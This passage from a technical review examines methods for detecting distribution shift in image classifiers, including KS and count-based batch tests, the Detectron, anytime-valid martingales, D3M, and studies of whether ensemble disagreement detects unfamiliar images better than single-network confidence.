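Storing more normal images reduces the number of new images needed to detect a shift. With 10,000 stored, a single test for a 10% shift needs about 540 new images instead of 1,030. The number stored also limits how low the threshold can go. With 1,000 normal images, it can't fall below 0.043, however large the new batch is.

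The published averages roughly fit the calculation. The detection rate was 0.52 for 50 images with half altered and 0.54 for 1,000 images with a tenth altered. The second set had 20 times as many images, while the calculation predicted that 25 times as many would be needed for the same detection rate. The averages mix too many kinds of shift for a more precise check.

Counting high scores is a simpler test than KS and can do much better when the altered images have extreme scores. Suppose only 1% of normal images score above some threshold, but 60% of altered images do. The full KS gap at that threshold is 0.59, close to the one in the table. A normal batch of 100 averages one image above the threshold and has four or more only 1.8% of the time. If ten of the 100 images are altered, the average rises to 6.9 and the chance of four or more rises to about 97%. Counting can therefore detect this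 shift with 100 images, while the KS test needs around 1,000.

The KS test is less efficient here because its threshold has to allow for random variation over the whole range of scores, and that variation is greatest near the middle. Rabanser and colleagues likewise suggest that outlier detection may suit the 10% case better. However, counting works well only if many altered images have much higher uncertainty scores than normal ones. If their scores are only moderately higher, few will cross the threshold for being counted.

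### Batch tests that use ensembles

In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) trained a deep ensemble on CIFAR-10, using five ResNet-18 networks that differed only in random seed. They used it to try to detect batches from CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set on which their classifier's accuracy fell from 87% to 77%.

Two tests for shift were run on the ensemble's predictions. The first, a KS test, compared the entropy of the averaged predictions on the new batch with the entropy on 1,000 normal images. The second, a binomial test, compared the fraction of images in the batch on which the five members did not all choose the same label with the fraction among normal images. The table gives detection rates over 100 batches of each size, with thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate.

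| Method | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier, BBSD | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Ensemble, entropy | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Ensemble, split votes | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Detectron, split votes | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Detectron, entropy | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

Both ensemble tests did far better than BBSD, but they differed from it in the score tested as well as the number of networks. BBSD used one network and ten corrected tests, whereas the ensemble's entropy needed only one test. The researchers did not report a KS test on one network's entropy, so the choice of score may account for some of the gain.

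The advantage also did not hold on every dataset. On microscope images of lymph nodes from a different hospital, BBSD detected the shift in 87% of batches of 50, compared with 82% for the ensemble's entropy and 13% for its split votes.

In these experiments the entire batch came from the shifted source. The dilution calculation gives a rough idea of how the ensemble would do if only part of it did. With 50 new images and 1,000 normal ones, the KS threshold is about 0.20. The test detected the shift from the ensemble's entropy 68% of the time, so the true gap was probably around 0.2. If only a tenth of the batch came from CIFAR-10.1, the gap would be around 0.02, which is less than half the lowest threshold possible with 1,000 normal images. The KS test would then usually miss the shift, however large the batch. Even with an almost unlimited supply of normal images, it would take about 4,600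 new ones to bring the threshold down to 0.02.

**The Detectron** is the method that Ginsberg and colleagues proposed themselves. An ordinary ensemble's members disagree by accident, while the Detectron trains networks to disagree on the new batch:

1. Copy the deployed classifier and continue training it on the original images with their correct labels. At the same time, penalise the copy when it agrees with the deployed classifier on a new image.
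2. Set aside the new images on which the copy now disagrees, and train another copy on the rest. Use up to five copies.
3. Record the share of the new batch on which any copy disagreed.
4. Do the same with 100 normal batches of equal size. Raise an alarm if the share for the new batch is higher than for 95 of them.

The penalty in the first step is the average of −log p(c) over every class c except the one the deployed classifier predicted. It is lowest when the copy spreads its probability evenly over those classes. The weight on each new image is 1/(n + 1), where n is the size of the batch, so disagreeing on the whole batch counts for less than classifying one more training image correctly.

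The method relies on a copy learning to disagree more easily on unfamiliar images. If the new images resemble the training images, the copy can hardly change its answers on them without also making mistakes on ordinary ones. If they differ, the training images barely constrain its answers, so it can change them freely.

Large networks can memorise the batch. With enough training, the copies disagreed on every image, normal or shifted, which made the test useless. The researchers therefore limited the training and stopped it early if accuracy on normal validation images dropped by more than 5%. They also found that the first images the copies disagreed on tended to be ones the deployed classifier had got wrong.

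*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proposes replacing the penalty with one that is mathematically equivalent for two classes but not for more, so the choice matters for ten-class datasets like CIFAR-10. The paper compares the two penalties in the Detectron on heart disease records with five severity levels, using batches of 10, 20 and 50.

Fashion-MNIST has had less attention. *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* applies a batch test to it using 30 networks sampled from one Bayesian network. The score measures how much the pattern of internal activity varies between the sampled networks. The researchers computed a p-value with a permutation test, which needs no formula for the distribution of the score. They pooled the scores of the two batches, shuffled them into two new groups many times, and counted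 how often the shuffled groups differed at least as much as the original batches.

With networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, the p-value was 0.001 for batches of MNIST digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs. These batches also consisted entirely of images from other datasets, so the shift was undiluted by Fashion-MNIST images. For new Fashion-MNIST images, the p-value was 0.053, barely above the threshold for a false alarm.

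### Testing one batch after another

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If a system runs that test on a fresh batch every hour and the data never shifts, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 hours.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring continues. Their method works like a series of bets:

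1. Keep a fixed set of n normal scores. In order, they divide the range of possible scores into n + 1 intervals.
2. Start with a stake of 1. Before each new image arrives, bet on which intervals its score is likely to fall in, using the pattern so far.
3. Pay out at odds that are fair if no shift has occurred.
4. Raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20.

With fair odds, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing twentyfold, so the overall false-alarm rate stays at or below 5%. Finding those odds is difficult because the next score is not equally likely to fall in each interval. An interval that already contains several new scores is probably wide, so the next score is more likely to fall there. Kuang and Xia proved that, without a shift, the chance that the t-th score falls in interval j is (1 + N_j)/(n + t), where N_j is the number of earlier new scores in that interval.

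This approach removes the need to choose a batch size, because the monitor can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but dilution still weakens detection. They showed that the number of images sufficient for detection grows as the inverse square of the shift's average effect on the betting score, apart from a logarithmic factor. Altering only a fraction d of the images multiplies that effect by d, so the number of images again scales as 1/d². They also proved that a fixed set of normal images limits the power of every method that guarantees its false-alarm rate for all possible distributions.

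The bets must also match how the shift changes the scores. A bet that scores will generally rise or fall gains nothing on average if a corruption makes the network more certain about some images and less certain about others by the same amount. Kuang and Xia therefore split the stake between a bet on direction and a bet on spread. They tested this on CIFAR-10-C with the entropy of a single ResNet-20, so how well it works with ensemble scores has yet to be measured.

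### Harmful and harmless shifts

A batch test can raise an unnecessary alarm even when the data really has changed. Rabanser and colleagues give an example from COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. They used views from 0° to 175° as the normal data and those from 180° to 355° as the new data. The test detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

Ginsberg and colleagues show the same point on MNIST. They trained a LeNet on digits rotated by 0°, 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°. Its accuracy was nearly the same at every tested angle from −5° to 85°, including angles not used in training. A batch of digits all rotated by 30° would therefore be a covariate shift for this network, but it would not meaningfully reduce its accuracy.

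The shift between MNIST's official training and test sets is harmless in the same sense. Rabanser and colleagues traced it by training a network to tell the two sets apart and looking at the images it classified most confidently, many of which were sixes. The sixes in the two sets differed with a p-value far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 0.05 divided by the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Different students contributed to the two sets, so handwriting may explain the difference.

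In any experiment with partly altered batches, a large enough batch can raise an alarm even if none of its images are altered, when the normal images come from MNIST's training set and the batch being tested comes from its test set. The researchers avoided this in their main experiments by reshuffling the held-out images before altering any of them. They also ran the test on unaltered batches to check for false alarms.

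Some batch tests compare images directly, without a classifier. The test in Santoro and Panaretos (2025), *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding*, uses a function that measures the similarity of each pair of images. It distinguished real MNIST digits from computer-generated imitations in 32% of trials with 100 images per sample, 82% with 200 and 99% with 300. It is useful for judging an image generator, but it can't show whether a digit classifier would misread the imitations. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) objects more generally that tests for changes in the data are independent of the model's performance and can therefore be too sensitive.

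The most direct way to measure how much a shift harms a classifier is to label some of the new images. Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling only those that a network most confidently identifies as new, then checking the classifier's answers on them. In their experiments, labelling between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of the images was enough to approximate the classifier's accuracy well.

When only part of a batch is altered, accuracy on the selected images can differ greatly from accuracy on the whole batch. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of normal images and 60% of blurred ones. If one camera in ten is blurred, overall accuracy is 95.1%, which may seem acceptable. The selected images will mostly come from the blurred camera, so accuracy on them will be close to 60%, low enough for an engineer to notice the problem and clean the lens.

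Other methods use disagreement between models to try to recognise harmful shift without labels. Ginsberg and colleagues define a covariate shift as harmful if some set of two or more models that all perform well on the original data is more likely to disagree on the new data. When two models disagree, at least one must be wrong, so disagreement is a reasonable warning sign. But it is only a proxy for lost accuracy, because the deployed model may be the one that is right, and the definition excludes shifts that lead every good model to the same wrong answer.

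In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) object that earlier disagreement tests offer no guarantee against false alarms on harmless shifts and need the training data after deployment. Their method, D3M, gives the network a final layer with a range of plausible outputs instead of fixed ones. For each batch, it draws many sets of predictions from that range and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the average prediction. It raises an alarm if this rate exceeds nearly all the rates from normal batches.

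Nguyen and colleagues proved that D3M detects harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones, but only under certain assumptions about the shift and the true labels. They tested it on CIFAR-10.1 and other datasets. D3M needs much less computation than the Detectron because it isn't retrained for each batch, but its predictions vary less because all the variation comes from the last layer. Most of the samples agree with the average prediction, so Nguyen and colleagues flatten the probabilities and draw labels at random from them to produce more disagreement. Some of the disagreement in D3M therefore comes from random draws on ambiguous images, whereas disagreement in a deep ensemble comes only from differences between its networks.

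## Checking whether disagreement adds anything

When an ensemble detects shift better than one of its members, disagreement is only one possible reason. The ensemble is usually more accurate as well, and averaging over several networks makes any score less noisy. Four controls help to separate these explanations:

| Control | Question |
|---|---|
| Confidence of single networks | Do members disagree more on a shifted image than on a normal one with the same single-network uncertainty? |
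| One larger network of equal accuracy | Does a better single network give the same gains? |
| Other network sizes | Does the result hold when the members are larger or smaller? |
| Other ensemble sizes | Does the score depend on how many members there are? |

### Disagreement at equal single-network uncertainty

Computing a single network's confidence takes one prediction per image, so a score that needs several predictions should add information beyond that confidence. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this for a score that uses one classifier and several versions of each image. They altered each image in six mild ways, such as a small rotation or JPEG compression, and measured how often the predicted label stayed the same and how much the confidence changed.

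On clean images, this score identified the classifier's mistakes less well on average than maximum probability did, in every family of models they tested. For one group of convolutional networks, its AUROC for separating wrong from correct predictions was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Their explanation is that an alteration can change the label only if the gap between the two highest logits is small compared with the change in the logits. The original prediction already contains that gap. The score beat the gap on noisy CIFAR-10-C images, but this advantage did not extend to kinds of shift left out of the fitting.

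In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison for ensembles. They trained five copies each of ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, the shifted images came from CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10-C and CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but takes its images from ImageNet.

They measured the uncertainty of a prediction p as U(p) = 1 − Σ p(c)², which is zero when one class gets all the probability. An ensemble's uncertainty then splits into two parts:

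U(p̄) = (1/N) Σ U(pₘ) + V

The first part is the members' average uncertainty. V is their disagreement, measured as the variance of their probabilities, summed over the classes. If three of five members are certain of one class and the other two are certain of another, the first part is zero and V is 0.48.

V was higher on shifted images than on normal ones, as earlier studies had found. But when Abe and colleagues compared normal and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty, the difference was only a few percentage points, or not statistically significant, for every network design and dataset they tried. They report similar results using mutual information instead of variance.

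An invented example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose images are either easy or hard. The members' average uncertainty is 0.02 and V is 0.01 on easy images, and they are 0.40 and 0.15 on hard ones. If 10% of normal images and 40% of shifted images are hard, the mean of V rises from 0.024 on normal images to 0.066 on shifted ones. But someone who already knows the members' average uncertainty on an image learns nothing more from V.

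The same point follows from Bayes' rule. Write u for the members' average uncertainty and v for their disagreement. The evidence that an image is shifted is the ratio of the probabilities of its scores with and without a shift:

p(u, v | shifted) / p(u, v | normal) = [p(u | shifted) / p(u | normal)] × [p(v | u, shifted) / p(v | u, normal)]

If disagreement at a given u has the same distribution in both groups, the last factor is 1 and the evidence depends only on u.

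Computing the members' average uncertainty requires running every member, so this control doesn't show that one network's confidence is as good as the ensemble's. It also doesn't cover new classes, such as house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, because all the shifted images belonged to the training classes.

Abe and colleagues also advise caution about the usual reading of ensemble disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, as distinct from noise in the observations. In an example where they could do exact Bayesian inference, the variance was higher away from the training data even after they controlled for that noise, but deep ensembles lacked this property.

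### A single larger network of equal accuracy

Disagreement does improve an ensemble's predictions, as measured by the Brier score. On any image, the ensemble's score equals the members' average score minus V. (The equation in the paper has the sign reversed.) In the three-to-two split above, the members average 0.80 and the ensemble scores 0.32 if the majority is right. If the minority is right, the figures are 1.20 and 0.72, so the gain is 0.48 in both cases.

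Abe and colleagues then tested whether a larger network brings the same gain on the same images as an ensemble. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network, a WideResNet-18-4. Both had Brier scores of about 0.08 on CIFAR-10 and 0.21 on CIFAR-10.1. For each image, the researchers measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The correlation between the improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

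Some correlation is inevitable because both improvements are measured against the same baseline. If the single ResNet-18 does badly on an image, almost any other model will do better. The researchers therefore computed the same correlation for pairs of equally good ensembles and pairs of single networks. The correlation between the ensemble and the wide network was about as strong as in those pairs.

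They also tested whether ensembles hold up better under shift than their performance on normal images would predict. Across 137 single networks trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on CINIC-10 rose linearly with accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the ensembles fell on the same line. Separate lines fitted to the ensembles and the single networks had coefficients that differed by at most 1%. Brier score and negative log-likelihood showed no visible difference between the two groups either. Mixing different network designs in one ensemble made no difference, although the members of such an ensemble should be more diverse.

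Calibration was harder to test this way because a single network's ECE on normal images hardly predicted its ECE on shifted ones, so there was no line to compare the ensembles with. Abe and colleagues used a squared version of the error instead, and again the ensembles had no advantage. But under strong corruption, ensembles stood out most clearly on ECE, so this part of their advantage is less well explained.

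Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling a network's filters did not help under medium or strong corruption. This seems to conflict with Abe and colleagues' result, but the two studies tested different things. Ovadia and colleagues increased the network's size by a fixed amount and measured the effect. Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that already matched the ensemble on normal images and tested whether it still matched the ensemble under shift. Doubling the filters also gives a network only about four times as many weights, while an ensemble of ten has ten times as many.

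The results would conflict only if the doubled network had matched the ensemble on clean images but done worse under corruption. Ovadia and colleagues describe the doubled network's performance only under corruption, and they compare it only with the original network. Together, the studies suggest that widening a network does not always improve it, but that a network that does as well as an ensemble on clean images will probably do about as well on shifted images of the same classes. A fair control should therefore match the ensemble's accuracy rather than its number of weights.

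Abe and colleagues call ensembling a reliable way to improve a model and note that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. An engineer may reasonably choose an ensemble because it is easy to build, but Abe and colleagues object to crediting its success to disagreement among its members.

### Disagreement shrinks as networks grow

If disagreement measures how much the data leave undetermined, larger networks should disagree more. A larger network can represent everything a smaller one can and more, so more settings of its weights fit the same images. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* with ensembles of ten fully connected networks. Each network had two hidden layers, ranging from 128 and 64 units to 2,048 and 1,024. The networks received raw images for MNIST and features from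 a pretrained network for CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

Moving to the next larger size never raised the average mutual information on MNIST, but it did in 17% of comparisons on SVHN and 15% on CIFAR-10. Adding training data should lower disagreement. It always did on MNIST, but in only 42% of comparisons on CIFAR-10.

Fellaji and Pennerath describe the same effect in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) and conclude that it harms the detection of OOD images. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) repeated their MNIST experiment with ensembles of ten fully connected networks. The narrowest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the wider ones had both sizes multiplied by a width factor. The table gives average mutual information in nats and the AUROC for separating Fashion-MNIST clothes from digits.

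| Width | Accuracy on digits | Disagreement on digits | Disagreement on clothes | AUROC, disagreement | AUROC, total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 98.0% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| ×4 | 98.6% | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| ×8 | 98.5% | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 | 0.847 |
| ×32 | 98.7% | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| ×128 | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

Disagreement fell by about three quarters on MNIST and by half on Fashion-MNIST from the narrowest networks to the widest. Accuracy hardly changed after the first increase in width, so better classification can't explain most of the fall. Total uncertainty was a slightly better detector than disagreement at every width.

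Christensen and colleagues found the same decline in convolutional networks. They trained four sizes of EfficientNet, from 4 million to 41 million weights, on seven classes of CIFAR-10 or MNIST and used the other three as new classes. As the networks grew, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both fell, and the epistemic share of the total dropped to about 20%. Accuracy and detection of the new classes improved. Aleatoric uncertainty often detected the new classes better than epistemic uncertainty did. This extends the doubts about disagreement to new classes, a kind of shift that Abe and colleagues did not test.

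The epistemic share falls partly because a small ensemble is limited in what it can express, and larger networks make more near-certain predictions. Adding members relaxes these limits, and the epistemic share did rise with ensemble size. Christensen and colleagues do not consider these limits the only cause.

### How averaging can hide disagreement

Kirsch offers an explanation that begins with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. Take S groups of M networks each and treat each group's averaged prediction as one member:

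1. Each group's prediction is an average over M networks drawn from the same population of trained networks.
2. As M grows, every such average approaches the average of the whole population.
3. The groups' predictions therefore become identical, and the disagreement between groups falls to zero.
4. The mutual information among all S × M networks equals the disagreement between groups plus the average disagreement within them. The total does not vanish, so what disappears between the groups must remain inside them.

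Suppose that on some image half of all possible networks are certain of class A and the other half are certain of class B. With very many groups, the disagreement between them is:

| Networks per group | Disagreement between groups (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 |
| 4 | 0.152 |
| 16 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.005 |

Total uncertainty is 0.693 nats in every row. With 100 networks per group, nearly all of it counts as aleatoric, because each group gives close to even odds. Someone who saw only the groups' predictions would conclude that the image was ambiguous, although each network's own prediction was certain.

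This part of the argument is a proof that applies to any kind of model. Kirsch observed the same collapse in groups of random forests, which are averages of decision trees.

The further claim that a wide network is itself a kind of ensemble is a hypothesis. Kirsch suggests that summing over the many units in a wide layer averages out differences between parts of the network, as averaging over a group does. If so, ensembles of wide networks would behave like ensembles of ensembles.

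To look for ensemble members hidden in a single network, Kirsch learned ten masks for one MNIST network of width ×64. Each mask kept some of the network's weights and removed the others. Training rewarded masks that differed from one another and still let the network classify digits well. The ten masked networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width, but their total uncertainty was worse at detecting images of clothes than the original network's entropy.

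The experiment shows that a wide network contains varied subnetworks that work, but not that the network's output is an average of them. The search for different masks may also have created some of the variety. Kirsch accepts that the results are consistent with the hypothesis but don't prove it.

### Why detection improves in some experiments and worsens in others

Dividing every score by four doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays the same. A change in the size of the scores matters only if the scores of normal and unfamiliar images change by different proportions or the order of individual images changes.

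In Kirsch's MNIST experiment, detection improved as the networks got wider, with the AUROC rising from 0.824 to 0.848. Average disagreement on clothes was 5.7 times as high as on digits for the narrowest networks and 11.5 times as high for the widest, although the difference between the two averages nearly halved. The larger EfficientNets were also more accurate, and the features that helped them classify familiar images may have helped separate the new ones.

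Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, ranging from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve, and used disagreement between the groups to detect images from SVHN. As the groups grew, disagreement between them shrank and its AUROC slowly declined. Kirsch considers the drop modest but large enough to separate the best methods from simple confidence scores. The networks and their overall average stayed the same, so the only information lost was which individual networks disagreed. This is evidence that this information helped detection for that pair of datasets.

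However, the number of groups changed along with their size, which the control for ensemble size is meant to prevent. Two groups give a much noisier estimate of disagreement than 24 single networks. If disagreement is measured as variance, going from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve lowers its expected value 23-fold. Averaging within groups accounts for a factor of 12, and having fewer groups accounts for the rest. A cleaner experiment would keep the number of groups fixed, as Kirsch did in a toy regression problem with ten groups of up to 64 networks.

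Kirsch also reports that Fellaji and Pennerath found detection to be significantly worse in larger fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, but not in those trained on MNIST. No one has established why the results differ between the two datasets. The effect of network size on detection therefore has to be measured for each network and dataset.

Raising disagreement does not reliably improve detection either. Fellaji and colleagues designed a loss that makes each of ten networks slightly favour a different class, as if one image in 21 carried that class's label. With this loss, disagreement rose with network size in at least 96% of comparisons, as their principle requires. Averaged over all network and training-set sizes, the loss raised disagreement on MNIST from 0.014 to 0.245 nats, but the AUROC against Fashion-MNIST fell from 0.883 to 0.862. On CIFAR-10, it raised disagreement from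 0.102 to 0.507 nats, and the AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.691 to 0.742.

A system with a fixed alarm threshold can fail even if the AUROC does not change at all. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold at 0.10 for an ensemble of small networks, then replaces them with larger ones whose scores are a quarter as high:

| | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Five normal images | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.12 | 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.0125, 0.03 |
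| Four foreign images | 0.04, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.01, 0.0375, 0.05, 0.075 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Foreign images above 0.10 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Normal images above 0.10 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The alarm never sounds with the large networks. A threshold of 0.025 would restore the original performance, but the AUROC doesn't show that the threshold needs to change. The engineer can avoid the problem by setting the threshold from the new ensemble's scores on normal images, for example at the level that only 5% of them exceed. Batch tests need the same precaution, because a KS test that compared the large networks' scores with stored scores from the small ones would report a shift even if the images had not changed.

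### Cheaper substitutes

BatchEnsemble saves memory by having its members rescale one shared set of weights. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate members need about 1,049,000 weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need about 266,000. Sharing weights also limits how the members can differ, because each member multiplies the shared weights by one factor per input and one per output and cannot adjust a single weight independently.

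The table adds BatchEnsemble and SVHN images to the earlier CIFAR-10 results from *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* Disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals mutual information here.

| Method | Clean accuracy | ECE, strongest corruption | AUROC, SVHN | False alarms at 95% detection, SVHN | Disagreement, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.323 | 0.893 | 31.8% | – |
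| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.308 | 0.888 | 29.7% | 0.010 |
| Dropout | 93.6% | 0.251 | 0.884 | 32.4% | 0.122 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.206 | 0.924 | 19.9% | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble was close to the single network on every measure, and its members hardly disagreed, even on the house numbers in SVHN. In a separate test with four small fully connected networks on MNIST, its members had almost identical predictions and weights. Dropout's predictions disagreed about twelve times as much as BatchEnsemble's on SVHN, but its AUROC was no higher.

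These results may not apply to every BatchEnsemble. The method's inventors reported stronger results with wider and deeper networks trained for 250 to 375 epochs (passes through the training set), compared with 75 in this study. The study attributes much of that difference to the larger networks. But *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) found that BatchEnsemble did about as well as a deep ensemble on industrial images. In both, the members disagreed little on familiar images and a lot on unfamiliar ones. Measuring disagreement takes little effort and can show whether an ensemble designed to save compute has in effect become one network.

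Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, builds an ensemble from one trained network. The method makes each member as follows:

1. Add a random change to the weights of a hidden layer.
2. Run training images through the changed layer. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 1,024.
3. Refit the next layer so that its outputs on those images are as close as possible to the original ones.
4. Keep all the other weights.

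The correction works on images like those in step 2 but may fail on others. Suppose two hidden units, a and b, have equal values on every training image, and the next layer computes a + b. One member doubles the output of a. The correction closest to the original weights gives the doubled unit a weight of 0.6 and b a weight of 0.8, so this member computes 1.2a + 0.8b. A second member doubles b instead and computes 0.8a + 1.2b. When a and b are both 3, each member gives 6, as the original network does. On a shifted image with a = 3 and b = 0, the original gives 3 and the members give 3.6 and 2.4.

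For CIFAR-10, Quint tested the method on near-OOD images from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and on far-OOD images from MNIST, SVHN and two other datasets:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | False alarms at 95% detection, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb-and-Correct | 95.6% | 0.916 | 0.951 | 33.1% |
| Deep ensemble of five | 96.6% | 0.911 | 0.946 | 40.4% |

The deep ensemble was more accurate, but Perturb-and-Correct detected unfamiliar images slightly better. Training the original network took 8,010 seconds, and creating the Perturb-and-Correct members added at most about 100 seconds. Training 50 separate networks would take about 400,500 seconds. Perturb-and-Correct makes the ensemble faster to build and smaller to store, but it doesn't speed up predictions, because each member must still process every new image.

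Perturb-and-Correct also helps show what disagreement adds, because it introduces variation without making the network more accurate. Quint applied it to a large network trained on ImageNet. Accuracy fell slightly, from 81.1% to 80.8%, but the AUROC was 0.765 for near-OOD images and 0.879 for far-OOD ones, compared with 0.735 and 0.860 for maximum probability. Without the correction, the same random changes scored below maximum probability, at 0.725 and 0.844, so variation helped only when the members still agreed on familiar images.

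This result differs from Abe and colleagues', since detection improved with no gain in accuracy. The shift involved new classes in one experiment and familiar classes in the other. Unlike Abe and colleagues' experiment, Quint's does not isolate disagreement, because its detection score was total uncertainty after a temperature correction.

Even so, a score that used only the original network detected unfamiliar images better than the ensembles in the ImageNet test. It measured the distance between an image's internal features and those of the training images, and reached 0.788 and 0.926. Quint also warns that a shift may not increase disagreement. In a simulation of a humanoid robot, Perturb-and-Correct had an AUROC of 0.343, so it usually gave the shifted data lower uncertainty than the normal data.

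## Testing for errors that all members share

The members of an ensemble can all be confidently wrong if they learn the same shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not under shift. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of training photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network can classify all of these photographs correctly from the background alone. If five networks do this, they will all label a cow in the desert a camel, and every uncertainty score will be close to zero.

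Testing on held-out photographs from the same source can't reveal that a classifier relies on the background instead of the animal. Those photographs also show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier that recognizes backgrounds scores as well on them as one that recognizes animals.

### Why different random starts may not help

The members of a deep ensemble share their training images, their design and a tendency to learn simple features first. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the classes with it. A feature that is negative for class A and positive for class B needs one cut, while a feature along which the classes alternate in five bands needs four. When simple and complex features both predicted the label perfectly, networks relied only on the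 simplest one, even when there were 249 complex features and one simple one. Changing the optimiser, the activation function or the scale of the starting weights made no difference.

A likely reason is that the simple feature soon leaves little error for other features to correct. With cross-entropy loss, the training signal from each image is proportional to the gap between the correct label and the predicted probability. In a two-class task, this gap starts at about 0.5. Once the simple feature has raised the probability of the correct class to 0.99, the gap is 0.01, so the signal for learning other features is only a fiftieth of its original size.

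Shah and colleagues also tested ensembles on artificial data. When several features were equally simple, networks with different starting weights relied on different features, and an ensemble of ten was about 20% more accurate than a single network. When one feature was simpler than the rest, every network relied on it whatever its starting weights, even though that feature was noisy and the others predicted the label perfectly. The networks therefore misclassified the same examples, and ensembles of three, five and ten all scored 75%, the same as a single network.

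Mixing different kinds of model does not reliably reduce shared errors either. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) studied systems that use disagreement between models to decide which cases need a more cautious answer. Replacing a nearest-neighbour classifier with a support vector machine lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.61 to 0.52 on network-intrusion data, but including a support vector machine raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.70 on diabetes data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests ensembles used in place of engineering simulations, concludes that researchers must check by experiment whether members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

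### Images joined from two datasets

To test for shared shortcuts, researchers build images with two features that agree in training and conflict later. Shah and colleagues placed an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. In training, a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a truck. At test time, experimenters can pair the halves at random and count the photograph as the correct answer:

| | Digit | Photograph | Correct label |
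|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test | 0 | Car | Car |
| Training and test | 1 | Truck | Truck |
| Test only | 0 | Truck | Truck |
| Test only | 1 | Car | Car |

An invented ensemble of five networks shows what can go wrong:

1. Each network learns to answer "car" for a 0 and "truck" for a 1. Training accuracy reaches 100%, and so does accuracy on new images with matching halves.
2. The ensemble receives a 0 above a truck. The members give "car" probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.99.
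3. The average is 0.984, so the ensemble confidently gives the wrong answer.
4. Total uncertainty is 0.082 nats, of which 0.080 is aleatoric and only 0.002 epistemic.
5. The same digit above a car gets identical scores, because the photograph has no effect on the outputs.

If all four combinations are equally common, accuracy is 50% while confidence stays near 98%, and the AUROC for separating mismatched from matched images is 0.5. If the last two members had instead relied on the photograph with the same confidence, the average probability for "car" would have been 0.60 and epistemic uncertainty would have been 0.593 nats, high enough to give a clear warning.

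Batch tests on the outputs would also fail here. Shah and colleagues warn that a detector based on logits or probabilities may miss a shift in features the network ignores. Testing the raw pixels one at a time wouldn't help, because each half on its own looks the same as in training. Detecting the new pairings would require testing both halves together.

Real networks behave much like the invented ones. Shah and colleagues trained four standard designs, including ResNet-50, and all reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Replacing the photograph with a random one left their logits essentially unchanged. The photographs were learnable, since one of the designs reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

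In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) paired 0s and 1s from MNIST with coats and dresses from Fashion-MNIST to make a dataset. When the clothing determined the correct label and the digit was random, an ordinary network had 52.9% accuracy, little better than guessing.

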